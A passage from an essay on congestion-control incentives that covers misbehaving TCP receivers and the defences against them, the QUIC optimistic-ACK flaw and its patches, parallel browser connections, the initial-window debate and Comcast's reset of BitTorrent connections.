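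The games also treat each choice as final. *On incremental deployability* (2018) models two flows on one link as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping congestion control whatever the other does. If the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both flows to defect. If it repeats without end, cooperation can last, provided that each flow cooperates only while the other does. This is hard to apply to the Internet, where a flow may share a bottleneck with thousands of others for a few seconds and cannot tell which of them cheated. Conditional cooperation seems more plausible among a handful of large software vendors, who deal with each other for decades and can inspect each other's traffic.

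All of these models except that of Bonald and colleagues assume that users want as much goodput as they can get. This is about right for a large download, but a video stream gains nothing beyond the rate it needs, and a short web page finishes loading before the sawtooth begins. Someone on a call would rather have short queues than more bandwidth, and on a home line that person's own download often fills the queue.

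## Receivers that lie about what has arrived

The defectors in these models are all senders. On the Web, however, the sender is usually a server with thousands of customers and no special interest in any one download. The person who wants that download to go faster is at the receiving end. The receiving software has no congestion window to enlarge, but it controls the acknowledgements, which are the sender's only evidence of congestion. If the acknowledgements are false, a sender that follows every rule will still send too fast.

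TCP's designers had some reason to trust receivers, because honest reports are normally in the receiver's own interest. A sender deletes its copy of any data that the receiver has acknowledged, so a receiver that acknowledges a packet it never got may end up missing part of its file.

### Three false reports

*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a receiver could often cheat and still get its file intact. It described three kinds of false report, all of which exploit what the standard required of senders rather than mistakes in particular software.

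A receiver can make the sender's window grow faster by splitting one acknowledgement (ACK) into many. Slow start enlarged the window by one packet for every ACK, and nothing required an ACK to cover a whole packet. If a receiver acknowledges each packet in ten pieces, the window grows from 1 packet to 11 in the first round trip and to 121 in the second. With one ACK per packet, it would grow to 2 and then 4.

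A receiver can also send extra duplicate ACKs. When a packet is missing, the receiver repeats its last ACK each time a later packet arrives. During fast recovery, the sender treats each repeat as a sign that a packet has left the network and sends a new one. A duplicate ACK doesn't identify the packet that prompted it, so the sender can't tell a real duplicate from a fake one.

The most powerful false report is an acknowledgement for data that has not arrived yet, which Savage and colleagues called optimistic acknowledgement. It shortens the RTT that the sender measures, and it hides losses because the receiver has already confirmed the lost packets. Under the throughput formula of Mathis and colleagues, halving the measured RTT doubles the rate, and the rate has no limit if no loss is reported. Early acknowledgements can leave holes in the data, but a Web client can request a missing piece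 separately, and a video player may skip it.

To test this, Savage and colleagues modified the TCP code of a Linux client, adding 24 lines for split acknowledgements, 11 for extra duplicates and 45 for early acknowledgements. With early acknowledgements, a Web download took about half its normal time. They also tested nine server operating systems. All nine were vulnerable to early acknowledgements, and most were vulnerable to split and duplicate ones. The exceptions included Linux 2.2, which withstood split acknowledgements, and Windows NT, which withstood extra duplicates.

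The change was only eighty lines of code, but it was in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and most people who wanted faster downloads could not have made it.

### From a faster download to a flooded network

Savage and colleagues had in mind a greedy Web user who wants the data. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* (Sherwood, Bhattacharjee and Braud, 2005) considers an attacker who acts as a receiver only to make servers flood the network. The risk of holes in the file restrains a greedy user a little, but it doesn't restrain an attacker who doesn't care about the data.

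The danger is that an ACK is much smaller than the traffic it can release. A bare ACK is 40 bytes and can confirm a whole window. Under TCP's original limit, a window holds up to 65,535 bytes, or about 67,000 bytes once split into about 45 packets with headers. Dividing that by 40 gives an amplification of 1,683, Sherwood and colleagues' figure for typical connections. They calculate that an attacker on a 56 kbit/s modem could induce almost 9 megabytes of traffic a second, spread over many servers.

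Their worst case is 32,554,441. It assumes the largest window that an extension to TCP permits, about a gigabyte, and very small packets, whose headers add to the load. (They say each packet carries 88 bytes of data, but their formula then gives about 39 million. The printed figure corresponds to 188 bytes.) Few servers would ever have a gigabyte in transit to one client, so this number is best read as the protocol's theoretical maximum.

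The measured figures are much lower but still large. Against a single server, the test program drew 252 bytes for each byte of attacker bandwidth from Linux, 202 from Solaris, 52 from Mac OS X and 41 from Windows XP. Sherwood and colleagues attributed the differences to their own unsophisticated program. They also had an honest client download a 100-megabyte file from a server on a 10 Mbit/s link. The download normally took 89 seconds, but it took 780 seconds during an attack from a home DSL line and 1,552 seconds during an attack from the local network.

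The Internet-wide collapse in the title is an extrapolation from these results. In simulations with up to 512 servers, the traffic came within 0.1% of the formula's prediction, but nobody has tried the attack with many attackers on the real Internet. Sherwood and colleagues considered such a test irresponsible and possibly illegal, and network operators had already blocked one author's home connection over the single-server tests. For comparison, they cited the Slammer worm of 2003, which peaked at about 31 gigabytes a second and filled many access links without bringing down the core of the network. They said they could not estimate how many attackers would bring down the core. The experiments do show that one dishonest receiver can seriously harm other users of the same server.

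### Counting bytes

Split acknowledgements have the simplest remedy. In *TCP Congestion Control with Appropriate Byte Counting (ABC)*, Allman (2003) proposed that the sender enlarge its window according to how many new bytes each ACK confirms, instead of by a fixed amount per ACK. Ten ACKs that each cover a tenth of a packet then count as one packet, so the receiver gains nothing by splitting its acknowledgements.

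Byte counting requires changing only the sender, and it also helps honest users. When a receiver acknowledges only every second packet, a sender that counts bytes still counts both, so the connection speeds up as quickly as it would if every packet were acknowledged. Allman's document had only experimental status, but the 2009 standard by Allman, Paxson and Blanton recommends a form of byte counting in slow start and cites split acknowledgements as a reason.

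The same standard allows senders to limit the effect of extra duplicate acknowledgements, but doesn't require it. Each duplicate is supposed to correspond to a packet that arrived, so a sender can stop responding to duplicates once it has received more of them than it has packets in transit. Neither measure works against early acknowledgements, which cover whole packets that the sender has sent.

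### Making the receiver prove receipt

Savage and colleagues proposed countering early acknowledgements with a nonce, a random number that the receiver can learn only from the packet itself. The sender puts a nonce in each packet, and the receiver returns the running total of all the nonces it has received. If the first three packets carry 27, 62 and 36, the correct total is 125. Suppose the sender expects 149 after further data. A receiver that hasn't received that data must guess the total, and if it returns 156, the sender rejects the acknowledgement.

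The receiver returns a running total because one ACK often covers several packets. If it only had to repeat the latest number, it could hide the loss of every packet before that one. With a total, a single missing packet makes the answer wrong. Savage and colleagues could therefore claim that, under their scheme, misbehaving can only slow a receiver's own transfer. Honesty is then the best strategy, and the sender doesn't have to assume anything about the receiver's motives.

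The TCP header has no field for a nonce or its total. Adding them would have meant defining a new option and deploying it on both servers and clients. Sherwood and colleagues considered hiding the nonce in the timestamp that many clients already echo. That requires no change to the client, but the client echoes single timestamps, not totals, so a receiver could still conceal losses.

A cut-down version did become an RFC. It protected explicit congestion notification (ECN), in which a router marks a packet to signal congestion instead of dropping it. The sender learns of the mark only if the receiver reports it. False reports are especially tempting with ECN because the marked packet arrives with its data intact, so the receiver gives up nothing by hiding the mark. If it hid a loss, it would have to do without the data or fetch it again.

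*Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces* (Spring, Wetherall and Ely, 2003) describes the ECN nonce, which used one random bit per packet. The ECN field already had two values meaning "this connection supports ECN", and the sender chose between them at random. A router that marked the packet overwrote that value. The receiver returned a one-bit sum of the values it had seen, so to hide a mark it had to guess the erased bit. According to Spring and colleagues, the sender has an even chance of catching the receiver each time an acknowledgement conceals a mark. After ten concealed marks, fewer than one cheat in a thousand would remain undetected.

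### Why a cheat declines an optional check

Moncaster, Briscoe and Jacquet identified the flaw in the ECN nonce in *A TCP Test to Allow Senders to Identify Receiver Non-Compliance* (2014), a draft submitted to the IETF. The nonce was optional, and the two ends agreed on whether to use it when they opened the connection, so a receiver that wanted to cheat could declare that it didn't support the nonce, or didn't support ECN at all.

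The sender might treat every receiver that declines the check as a suspect, and the designers of the ECN nonce said it was entitled to. This is practical only if few honest receivers decline. Suppose one receiver in 10,000 cheats, and 5% of the honest ones support the check. About 9,500 of the 10,000 then decline, and only one of them is a cheat. A server that slowed them all down would drive away nearly all its customers to catch that one. If 99.9% of honest receivers supported the check, only about ten would decline along with the cheat, and the server could be strict. An optional check therefore starts to work only once almost everyone has adopted it, and until then nobody has much reason to adopt it.

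The nonce never got near that point. Moncaster and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no implementations existed, although the IETF later referred to deployment "in limited environments". In November 2017 the IETF announced in *Moved to Historic* that it had retired the nonce. It acknowledged that this check on honesty worked as specified, but the nonce had not been widely used, and other experiments needed the header value it reserved because header space is scarce.

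### Leaving a packet out on purpose

Sherwood and colleagues had already found a way around the adoption problem. Their server occasionally skips a randomly chosen packet and sends the ones after it. An honest receiver detects the gap and repeats its last ACK, as every TCP receiver must. The server then sends the missing packet without cutting its window, because congestion didn't cause the gap. A dishonest receiver that hides losses can't tell the deliberate gap from an ordinary loss, so it acknowledges the packet that the server never sent, and the server closes the connection.

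This tests behaviour that TCP already requires, so the receiver has nothing new to install or decline. Sherwood and colleagues compared it with the alternatives.

| Defence | Efficient for honest users | Stops all variants | Can spread gradually | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonces with a running total | yes | yes | no | client and server |
| Nonces in timestamps | yes | no | yes | server |
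| Bandwidth cap per client | no | no | yes | no change to TCP |
| Help from the network | yes | yes | no | no change to TCP |
| Random pauses in sending | no | no | yes | server |
| Skipped packets | yes | yes | yes | server |

An attacker can get around a bandwidth cap meant to limit flooding by drawing on more servers, and the cap also slows down honest clients that have fast connections.

Each packet the server skips delays an honest client by one round trip. When the server skipped one packet every 100 to 200 ACKs, the 100-megabyte download took 89.17 seconds instead of 89.14. Even skipping one every 10 to 20 ACKs added only about half a percent to the download time. These figures are for a long transfer on a local network with SACK enabled. The extra round trip would have a larger effect on a short exchange over a long path.

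Moncaster and colleagues objected to the reliance on SACK. Without SACK, the sender can't see whether the network has lost another packet while the deliberate gap is open, so the gap may hide real congestion for up to a round trip. But SACK is optional, which brings back the problem that a cheating receiver can decline to use it. Since SACK was by then in wide use, they thought it might be feasible, "but controversial", for servers to discriminate against receivers without it.

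They preferred a two-stage test. The sender first sends a packet three to six places late. An honest receiver sends duplicate ACKs until the packet arrives. A receiver that sends none is suspect, but the sender does not act on this alone, since packets sometimes change order on the way, which may undo the delay. Instead, it withholds another packet until the receiver reports it missing. If the receiver acknowledges anything beyond the gap, it is non-compliant. Without SACK, the sender cuts its window during this stage as though the loss were real, so that the test can't make congestion worse.

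A cheating receiver might wait to see whether the late packet arrives, then send the duplicates that an honest receiver would have sent. But waiting makes the RTT look longer, which slows the transfer, so the receiver must either report honestly or lose the speed it was trying to gain. This method has the same property as the nonces of Savage and colleagues, and it needs no cooperation from the receiver.

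Moncaster and colleagues recommended closing a cheating client's connection but advised against blacklisting its address, because many customers of an Internet provider may share a few addresses, and a third party might forge ACKs to get somebody else banned. They also pointed out that running the test benefits the server itself, since a cheating client takes capacity that could go to other customers.

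Neither test caught on, even though the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team warned 80 equipment manufacturers and vendors about early acknowledgements in 2005. According to *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (Tatschner, Peters and colleagues, 2023), TCP developers decided against the countermeasures because they would reduce performance. Since the measured reduction was well under 0.1%, that reasoning makes more sense if the developers were thinking of short, delay-sensitive connections, or of the work of adding deliberate losses to code designed to avoid them, to stop an attack that nobody had reported.

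### A second chance in QUIC

QUIC, a newer protocol that began at Google and became an IETF standard in 2021, does TCP's job on top of UDP and encrypts nearly everything, including the acknowledgements. Its engineers could build in a defence from the start, and its design lets a sender run the skipping test with almost no overhead. TCP numbers the bytes of the data, so a sender can leave a gap in the numbers only by withholding data. QUIC numbers the packets instead, never uses a number twice, and sends lost data again under a new number. A QUIC sender can therefore go from packet 3 straight to packet 5 without delaying any data, and if a receiver acknowledges packet 4, the sender knows the acknowledgement is false.

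The standard describes early acknowledgements and suggests this remedy, but only as something an endpoint "MAY" do. In IETF standards, "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" marks something an implementer needs a good reason to omit, and "MAY" marks something entirely optional. The IETF working group could not agree to make skipping packet numbers mandatory.

Tatschner and colleagues searched the code and public discussions of 13 QUIC libraries and found the defence in only three. The word "MAY" in the standard probably contributed. But they also found only three libraries with a defence against clients that tie up a server with many slow connections, which the standard marks "SHOULD", and almost no trace of one against forged connection resets, which it marks "MUST". They acknowledge that their search could have missed things. Still, even compulsory wording doesn't guarantee that developers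 will write a protection when connections work well without it.

Two years later, Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, observed the traffic of 16 QUIC servers instead of reading their code. Eleven never skipped a number, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mozilla. Five did, including Quinn and Amazon's s2n-quic. Tatschner and colleagues had found no such check in those two libraries, so either the libraries had added it since or the earlier search had missed it. Three servers didn't even verify that they had sent the packets a client acknowledged.

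Navarre and Bonaventure then ran a dishonest client against the eleven, over a simulated 5 Mbit/s link. Some servers sent more than 200 times as fast as they should have. Microsoft's reached 1.5 Gbit/s, 300 times the link's capacity, but only for about two seconds. The client then acknowledged a packet too soon, and the server closed the connection. Alibaba's kept up an inflated rate for 50 seconds. With permission, they also tested a large commercial content delivery network, which stores copies of websites close to their visitors. Its server sent up to 100 Mbit/s towards a client limited to 1 Mbit/s, and they deliberately did not push it further.

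A firewall might notice TCP acknowledgements running ahead of the data, but it cannot read QUIC's because they are encrypted, so only the server can run the check. The volume of traffic from the dishonest client also looked normal.

Navarre and Bonaventure reported the flaw to the developers before publishing, and several fixed it immediately. Cloudflare's response is the best documented, in *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025). Cloudflare delivers web content for other companies and maintains quiche, one of the three libraries that accepted acknowledgements for packets never sent. It received the report on 10 April 2025, finished a patch on 2 May and had updated its own servers by 16 May. The patch closed two vulnerabilities in versions of quiche before 0.24.4, CVE-2025-4821 for the missing verification and CVE-2025-4820 for the missing skips.

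The standard doesn't say how often to skip packet numbers. Navarre and Bonaventure's patch for quiche skipped at most one in every 131,072. In their test, the server took 17 seconds to catch the cheating receiver, although the rate never went above 18 Mbit/s in that time. Cloudflare tied the interval to the congestion window. After each skip, quiche waits for 20 packets plus a random number between half the window and twice the window. With a window of 10 packets, that is 25 to 40 packets. With a window of 1,000, it is 520 to 2,020, or about one test every round trip or two. A connection that speeds up by cheating is therefore tested again after roughly the same number of round trips, however fast it has become.

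Navarre and Bonaventure also presented their results to the IETF's QUIC working group in Madrid and argued for changing "MAY" to "SHOULD" in the standard. Their experience suggests that wording may matter less than a working demonstration. The published standard had included the suggestion for four years, and most servers ignored it. Cloudflare deployed a patch across its network within five weeks of a bug report that showed a server sending at many times the proper rate.

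### Whether anyone has cheated this way

Fifteen years after Savage and colleagues published, Moncaster and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of any TCP implementation exploiting these weaknesses. They added that this might simply be because no test for such cheating was widely available.

Their warning about their own evidence is fair, because without a test, a server can't distinguish a client that cheats carefully from one with a short path and little packet loss. The same caution applies to Cloudflare's 2025 statement that it had found no sign of exploitation. Cloudflare did at least investigate its own systems, but attackers would choose this attack partly because it is hard to detect. Flooding on the scale that Sherwood and colleagues feared would be hard to overlook, so the lack of any record of it is some evidence that it hasn't happened. But a modest number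 of clients could well have cheated for somewhat faster downloads without being noticed.

Such cheating was probably rare. A user would have had to modify the kernel, and a vendor that shipped a dishonest version would have been publicly responsible for it. Users also had an easier way to speed up downloads. Moncaster and colleagues expected that "download accelerators", programs sold for this purpose, might one day send early acknowledgements, but noted that most opened several connections at once instead. Any program can do that without special privileges and without risking gaps in the file.

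The kernel is less of an obstacle with QUIC, whose designers placed it outside the operating system so that they could update it quickly. A browser or app that uses QUIC carries its own acknowledgement code, so its developer could make it send false reports through an ordinary update, without modifying the kernel. Facebook said in 2020 that QUIC and HTTP/3, the version of the Web's protocol that runs over it, carried more than 75% of its Internet traffic.

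## Browsers and servers that claim a larger share

A download accelerator can take a larger share without falsifying acknowledgements, because TCP does not limit how many connections a program may open. Each connection can follow AIMD exactly while the program gets several times the share of a program that opens only one. Web browsers made opening several connections normal. Web servers found another advantage in the first round trip of a connection, when the sender must choose how much to send before it has any feedback.

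### Six connections against one

Suppose seven flows with equal RTTs share a bottleneck, each getting about a seventh of it. If six belong to one browser and the seventh is somebody's file transfer, the browser gets about 86% of the link. Together its flows add six packets per round trip. When one of them loses a packet and halves its window, the browser's total falls by only a twelfth. The effect is much the same as that of a single flow with a larger increase and a smaller cut, although each of the six still adds one packet per round trip and halves its window after a loss.

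Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, give a general formula. On a link of capacity C with m users, a user with nᵢ connections and an RTT of Rᵢ gets

C × (nᵢ/Rᵢ) / (n₁/R₁ + … + nₘ/Rₘ).

RTT can outweigh the number of connections. Six connections with an RTT of 200 milliseconds get only 37.5% of a link they share with a single connection whose RTT is 20 milliseconds.

The HTTP/1.1 standards of 1997 and 1999 allowed a browser two connections per server. Gettys (2011), who helped write both, explains in *IW10 Considered Harmful* that Internet providers' modem banks often had so little buffer memory that several simultaneous connections could easily overflow it.

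*A Client-Side Argument for Changing TCP Slow Start* (Belshe, 2010), a set of slides from Google's Chromium browser project, describes how websites and browsers got past the limit of two connections per server. A typical page on a top-100 site came to need about 40 requests, and making them two at a time was a bottleneck. Site owners got around the limit first, by spreading their images and scripts over several subdomains, which the browser treated as separate servers. Browser makers eventually raised the limit from two to six. With six connections to each of six subdomains and three packets at the start of each connection, a site could send a user 108 packets before the first ACK went back.

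Browser makers had a technical reason to open parallel connections, which keep one slow response from holding up the others. But Dukkipati, Refice and colleagues at Google wrote in *An Argument for Increasing TCP's Initial Congestion Window* that browsers did it "mostly to boost start-up performance". They also cite a test of how many connections a browser would open for one page if the site prompted it to. Firefox 2 opened 24, and Internet Explorer 8 opened 180 without reaching its limit.

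### A game of opening connections

Zhang and colleagues asked what would happen if users chose how many connections to open. In their game, several users running standard TCP share one bottleneck and have unlimited data to send.

In the first version, users care only about goodput. One more connection always increases a user's share, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to open as many as they can. If all users are alike, nobody ends up with a larger share than before, but the loss rate is higher. The link still delivers its full capacity, so Zhang and colleagues measure efficiency by how much users have to send to get that amount delivered. At a loss rate of p, users send 1/(1 − p) packets for each one delivered, which is 2 packets at 50% loss and 10 at 90%. As the permitted number of connections grows, p approaches 1 and the efficiency loss grows without bound. Zhang and colleagues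 contrast this with the TCP Game, in which Reno and drop-tail queues kept greedy senders reasonably efficient.

The second version subtracts a penalty from each user's goodput, equal to β times everything that user sends, where β is between 0 and 1. The penalty can represent either limited resources or concern for the network, with the same mathematics. The total that users send is then always less than 1/β times the minimum needed. If β is 0.7, for example, they send less than 1.43 times that minimum.

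Users can still behave strangely within that bound. In one example, two users share a 10 Mbit/s link and each opens about 660 connections. Solving the model's equations for β = 0.7 gives a loss rate of about 22%, so the two users send 1.29 packets for each one delivered. These figures fall as more users join, until everyone opens one connection. They also fall in a third version of the model, which accounts for the memory and processing that each open connection uses.

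Zhang and colleagues conclude that parallel connections might not lead to congestion collapse. They are probably right about the Web, for the simpler reason that a browser loading a page with 40 objects has no use for 660 connections. Their model has only one link, so it leaves out Floyd's second kind of collapse.

### The handicap of using one connection

SPDY, Google's experimental replacement for HTTP/1.1, sent all of a site's requests over a single connection. HTTP/2 grew out of SPDY, and QUIC also carries many requests at once over one connection. Browsers using these protocols no longer had a technical reason to open six connections to a site. With one connection instead of six, a page competing with one file transfer could expect half of the link instead of six sevenths.

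Belshe reported that SPDY sent 40% fewer packets and 15% fewer bytes than HTTP. But a browser that switched to it gave up an advantage at the start of each page. At three packets per connection, an ordinary browser began with 18 packets from each subdomain and SPDY with 3. On a path with a long RTT, that could cost several round trips. Belshe argued that the question was no longer whether to increase the initial window, because browsers had already increased it by opening more connections. If TCP could not raise its own limit, the slides conclude, the next version of HTTP would probably not use TCP. (HTTP/2 did use it, but HTTP/3 does not.)

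### From one segment to ten

The initial window is the amount a sender may transmit before the first ACK arrives, counted in segments that each fill one packet. In 1988 it was one segment. According to *Increasing TCP's Initial Window*, a page kept by ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley, an IETF working group agreed in December 1997 on two segments and in March 1998 on an experiment with three or four. The IETF made the larger value optional, saying that a sender "MAY" use it. In 2002, RFC 3390, by Allman, Floyd and Partridge, set the standard limit at two to four segments depending on their size, or three for ordinary Ethernet packets.

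At first, most servers stayed well within this limit. *TCP's Initial Window* (Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld, 2019) cites a 2004 survey of 85,000 servers in which most used one or two segments and only 1% used more than four. By 2009, another study had found that up to 15.8% of flows started with more data than the standard allowed.

Google's engineers argued that the limit had not kept up with network speeds. An initial window of 4 kilobytes and an RTT of 200 milliseconds allow less than 200 kbit/s in the first round trip, while the average connection worldwide ran at 1.7 Mbit/s. Most web transfers end during slow start, so the initial window largely determines how long they take. RFC 6928, which later raised the limit, gives the number of round trips for transfers without loss.

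| Segments to send | Starting with 3 | Starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 46 | 6 | 3 |
| 79 | 8 | 4 |

Dukkipati and colleagues tested ten segments by running Google's servers at that setting for a week and comparing the results with a second week at three. They reported results from two data centres, one of which served many users with slow connections.

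| | Average users, 3 segments | Average users, 10 segments | Slower users, 3 segments | Slower users, 10 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, average time | 582 ms | 514 ms | 823 ms | 751 ms |
| Search, 99th percentile | 3,696 ms | 2,937 ms | 5,986 ms | 5,076 ms |
| Data resent, all services | 1.98% | 2.29% | 3.54% | 4.21% |
| Data resent, Maps | 3.27% | 4.17% | 3.94% | 5.79% |

The average search response arrived 11.7% sooner from the first data centre and 8.7% sooner from the second. Even users on dial-up lines gained, partly because of how TCP recovers from loss. Fast retransmit needs three duplicate ACKs. If a sender has only three packets in transit and one is lost, it can get at most two, so it has to wait for its retransmission timer to expire.

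Google Maps was the exception. It used two subdomains, so a browser could open up to twelve connections to it and receive as many as 120 packets at once. At the second data centre, the slowest 1% of Maps responses took 80 milliseconds longer than before. In a smaller trial with search traffic, responses were faster with 16 segments than with 10, but slower again with 42.

In July 2010, Chu, Dukkipati and colleagues (2010), all at Google, submitted a draft to the IETF proposing a standard initial window of ten segments. That November, the blogger Ben Strong tested why Google's pages loaded so fast and found that its servers already exceeded the limit in RFC 3390. Microsoft's exceeded it by much more. *Google, Microsoft Cheat On Slow-Start*, a summary by kdawson on the news site Slashdot, quoted Strong asking whether other developers should join the "arms race" or "let Google have all the page-load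 glory". A reader's comment there put Google's initial window at 8 segments or more and Microsoft's at 43. These numbers are second-hand, but if Microsoft's is right, its initial window was about the size at which Google's own trial had found responses getting slower.

### Objections in the IETF

Some engineers objected to any change in slow start. In the 2010 Linux mailing list thread *Raise initial congestion window size / speedup slow start?*, one developer replied that the standard required slow start in order to prevent congestion collapse, and blamed slow pages on badly designed sites and servers.

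Gettys, then at Bell Labs, objected more specifically that ten segments would do little harm on their own but would multiply the effect of the browsers' parallel connections. Most home lines had a single queue with far too much memory, a problem he had named bufferbloat. A large burst of web traffic would fill that queue without causing any loss, delaying any phone call or game on the same line. He calculated the delay for bursts of full-sized packets.

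| Connections | 1 Mbit/s, 4 packets each | 1 Mbit/s, 10 packets each | 50 Mbit/s, 4 packets each | 50 Mbit/s, 10 packets each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 ms | 240 ms | 1.9 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 6 | 288 ms | 720 ms | 5.8 ms | 14 ms |
| 30 | 1,440 ms | 3,600 ms | 29 ms | 72 ms |

Delays measured with Google's image search on a 50 Mbit/s cable line were as long as these, and sometimes twice as long. Gettys accepted Google's results but argued that they left out the relevant harm. Google had measured its own response times and retransmissions, which would not show that somebody's call had broken up.

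Pane (2011) replied that the shared queue was the real problem. HTTP/1.1 was slow because it sent small messages one after another, and this inefficiency happened to leave room for calls and games. Calls and games would lose that room whenever somebody made the Web more efficient, whether through larger windows or the better protocols that Gettys himself recommended. Pane therefore wanted shorter queues, or queues that gave some traffic priority. Something similar happened with Reno, whose poor recovery from loss had discouraged greedy sending until engineers fixed it.

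### Approval with conditions

The IETF's RFC 6928, *Increasing TCP's Initial Window* (Chu, Dukkipati and colleagues, April 2013), allowed an initial window of ten segments. It had only experimental status, although the 2010 draft had asked for a standard. Anyone who used the larger window was supposed to monitor losses and retransmissions and return to the old limit if there was trouble. Systems that could not do this "MUST NOT" turn on the larger window by default.

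Chu and colleagues answer each objection in an appendix. In a laboratory test under light to medium load, flows that started with three segments did only slightly worse when competing with flows that started with ten. Long transfers got more throughput, perhaps because the short flows finished sooner and left the link free. Results for mobile networks were mixed. On Gettys's main point, they concede that there were no adequate studies of calls and other real-time traffic. They also admit that the sender's software may be unable to detect harm to other people's traffic in a distant network.

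They asked browser makers to respect the two-connection limit as well, and hoped that a larger initial window would remove the temptation to exceed it. Some browsers, including Google's own Chrome, opened six connections, which together started with 18 packets. With the larger window, a browser that used one connection would start with 10 packets, but one that kept all six would start with 60.

Many servers had changed by then. Saffron (2012) noted in *why upgrading your linux kernel will make your customers much happier* that Google and Microsoft used an initial window of ten segments on their servers and that Linux had adopted the change. Linux runs a large share of web servers, so the new value was spreading through ordinary upgrades at least a year before the IETF approved it. Probably few of the people who installed those upgrades set up the monitoring that RFC 6928 required.

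### Beyond ten

APNIC's *TCP initial window configurations in the wild* (2018) reported that over 80% of the million most popular sites used an initial window of ten segments. In what appears to be the most recent broad measurement, Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld scanned random samples of the whole Internet and found that the share of web servers using ten segments rose from about 54% in May 2017 to about 67% a year later.

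Rüth and colleagues found that large content delivery networks (CDNs) had moved to larger initial windows, most of them below 50 segments but some as high as 100. Several CDNs used different values for different customers or types of content, and some varied them by the user's network. These measurements are more than seven years old, so the settings may well have changed.

On a 7 Mbit/s line, 100 full-sized packets take about 170 milliseconds to transmit, and a short queue would drop most of them if they arrived together. Some CDNs avoid this with pacing, which spreads the packets out over time. Sending 100 packets evenly over a 100-millisecond round trip produces about 12 Mbit/s, which a fast line can carry without a queue. In laboratory tests against competing traffic, Rüth and colleagues found that pacing was key to making large initial windows work. They suggest that data rate describes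 the load on the network better than the number of segments.

In 2015, Allman proposed a similar rule. According to GÉANT's *TCP's Initial Congestion Window (ICW, IW or initcwnd)*, it would have let senders choose any initial window under certain conditions, provided they paced anything above ten segments evenly over the first round trip.

### Cheating or a new norm

Both practices weakened the throttle to benefit the companies that adopted them. Fast pages keep visitors, and Gettys thought Google understood this better than anyone. Browser makers did not change AIMD, but they exceeded HTTP's limit on connections, which was meant to protect the network. Google's servers exceeded TCP's limit while the proposal to change it was still being discussed.

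But Google also published its results, including the bad ones for Maps, and asked the IETF to let everyone use the same setting. A cheat would avoid doing either, because its advantage lasts only as long as others keep to the rule.

Google's larger window therefore broke the existing norm while openly testing a new one. Microsoft does not seem to have published a comparable case for its window of 43 segments, which, if the figure is right, looks more like a plain breach or a configuration mistake.

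The larger initial window was tolerable for several reasons. It affects only the start of a connection, and the sender still has to halve its window when it detects congestion later. Linux gave the new value to everyone who upgraded, so Google's advantage over other sites soon shrank. Faster lines also reduced the delay to others, since ten packets occupy a 1 Mbit/s line for 120 milliseconds but a 50 Mbit/s line for 2.4 milliseconds. Because the bottleneck is often the user's own access line, much of the harm falls on the household that requested the page.

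The way the limit changed is less reassuring. Belshe argued for raising one limit because browsers were already exceeding another, and the IETF approved ten segments after large companies and Linux had adopted them. CDNs then exceeded ten segments without waiting for a new rule. Self-interest does restrain senders somewhat, because too large a burst causes losses that slow their own pages, as Google found at 42 segments. But this restraint is weak on a line with a very large buffer, where packets are delayed rather than lost and the delay also affects everyone else using the line.

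## BitTorrent and the choice to yield

Browsers use their parallel connections for a few seconds at a time, while file-sharing programs keep many connections busy for hours. BitTorrent, the best known file-sharing protocol, splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also uploads pieces to others. In the 2000s it ran over ordinary TCP, so it got a separate share of the link for each connection, as a browser does.

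BitTorrent's uploads first caused trouble for its own users. *uTorrent transport protocol* (Norberg, 2009) explains that DSL and cable modems often had room for several seconds' worth of outgoing packets. Gettys called this excess buffering "bufferbloat". It meant that BitTorrent's uploads added seconds of delay to the same user's phone calls, email and browsing, since even the request for a web page had to wait behind the uploads.

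The usual remedy was to limit BitTorrent to 80% of the line's upload capacity. On a 1 Mbit/s line, this left only 200 kbit/s for other traffic, and wasted that 200 kbit/s when there was no other traffic. Users also had to know their line's capacity and set the limit themselves.

### Comcast's forged resets

In the summer of 2007, customers of Comcast, the second-largest broadband provider in the United States, noticed that their BitTorrent uploads kept failing. A spokesman said the company did not block or throttle any traffic. In October the Associated Press published tests showing that Comcast was interfering with file sharing.

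*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008), a ruling by the US Federal Communications Commission, describes the method. A computer that detects a serious fault in a TCP connection can send a reset packet, which tells the other computer to close the connection. Comcast's equipment counted the peer-to-peer uploads in an area. When it found too many, it sent reset packets to both computers on some of the connections, and each packet appeared to come from the other computer. Both computers then closed the connection, and neither could tell that Comcast had intervened.

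Comcast said that it did this only when the network was busy. One customer, Robert Topolski, tested his connection at different hours and found that about 40% of his established BitTorrent upload connections were reset no matter the hour. In July 2008 Comcast admitted that its system acted regardless of the time of day or the overall level of congestion. It said the system affected about 10% of peer-to-peer uploads.

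The FCC ruled 3-2 against Comcast in August 2008. It found the resets poorly matched to congestion because they affected light BitTorrent users but not heavy users of other programs. It also noted that video delivered over BitTorrent competed with Comcast's own video-on-demand service. It suggested that Comcast instead charge for heavy use, slow the heaviest users whatever programs they ran, or work with the makers of the software.

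Comcast had by then agreed to change its system, so the FCC imposed no fine and mainly ordered it to disclose its plans. In April 2010 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, cancelled the order in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court held that the FCC had not shown that it had authority over Comcast's network management, and did not decide whether the resets were reasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had run its own tests, expected the ruling to have little effect on Comcast's subscribers because the company had already agreed to stop.

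Engineers were meanwhile looking for a technical answer. The IETF's *P2P Infrastructure Workshop Announcement, May 28, 2008* invited both Comcast and BitTorrent to present their experiences, and noted that applications seeking the fastest transfers had largely circumvented TCP's way of sharing capacity. By that December, BitTorrent Inc., the company behind the protocol, was testing a replacement for TCP in µTorrent, its popular file-sharing program. The replacement, the micro transport protocol (uTP), runs over UDP and slows down before standard TCP would.

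### How LEDBAT works

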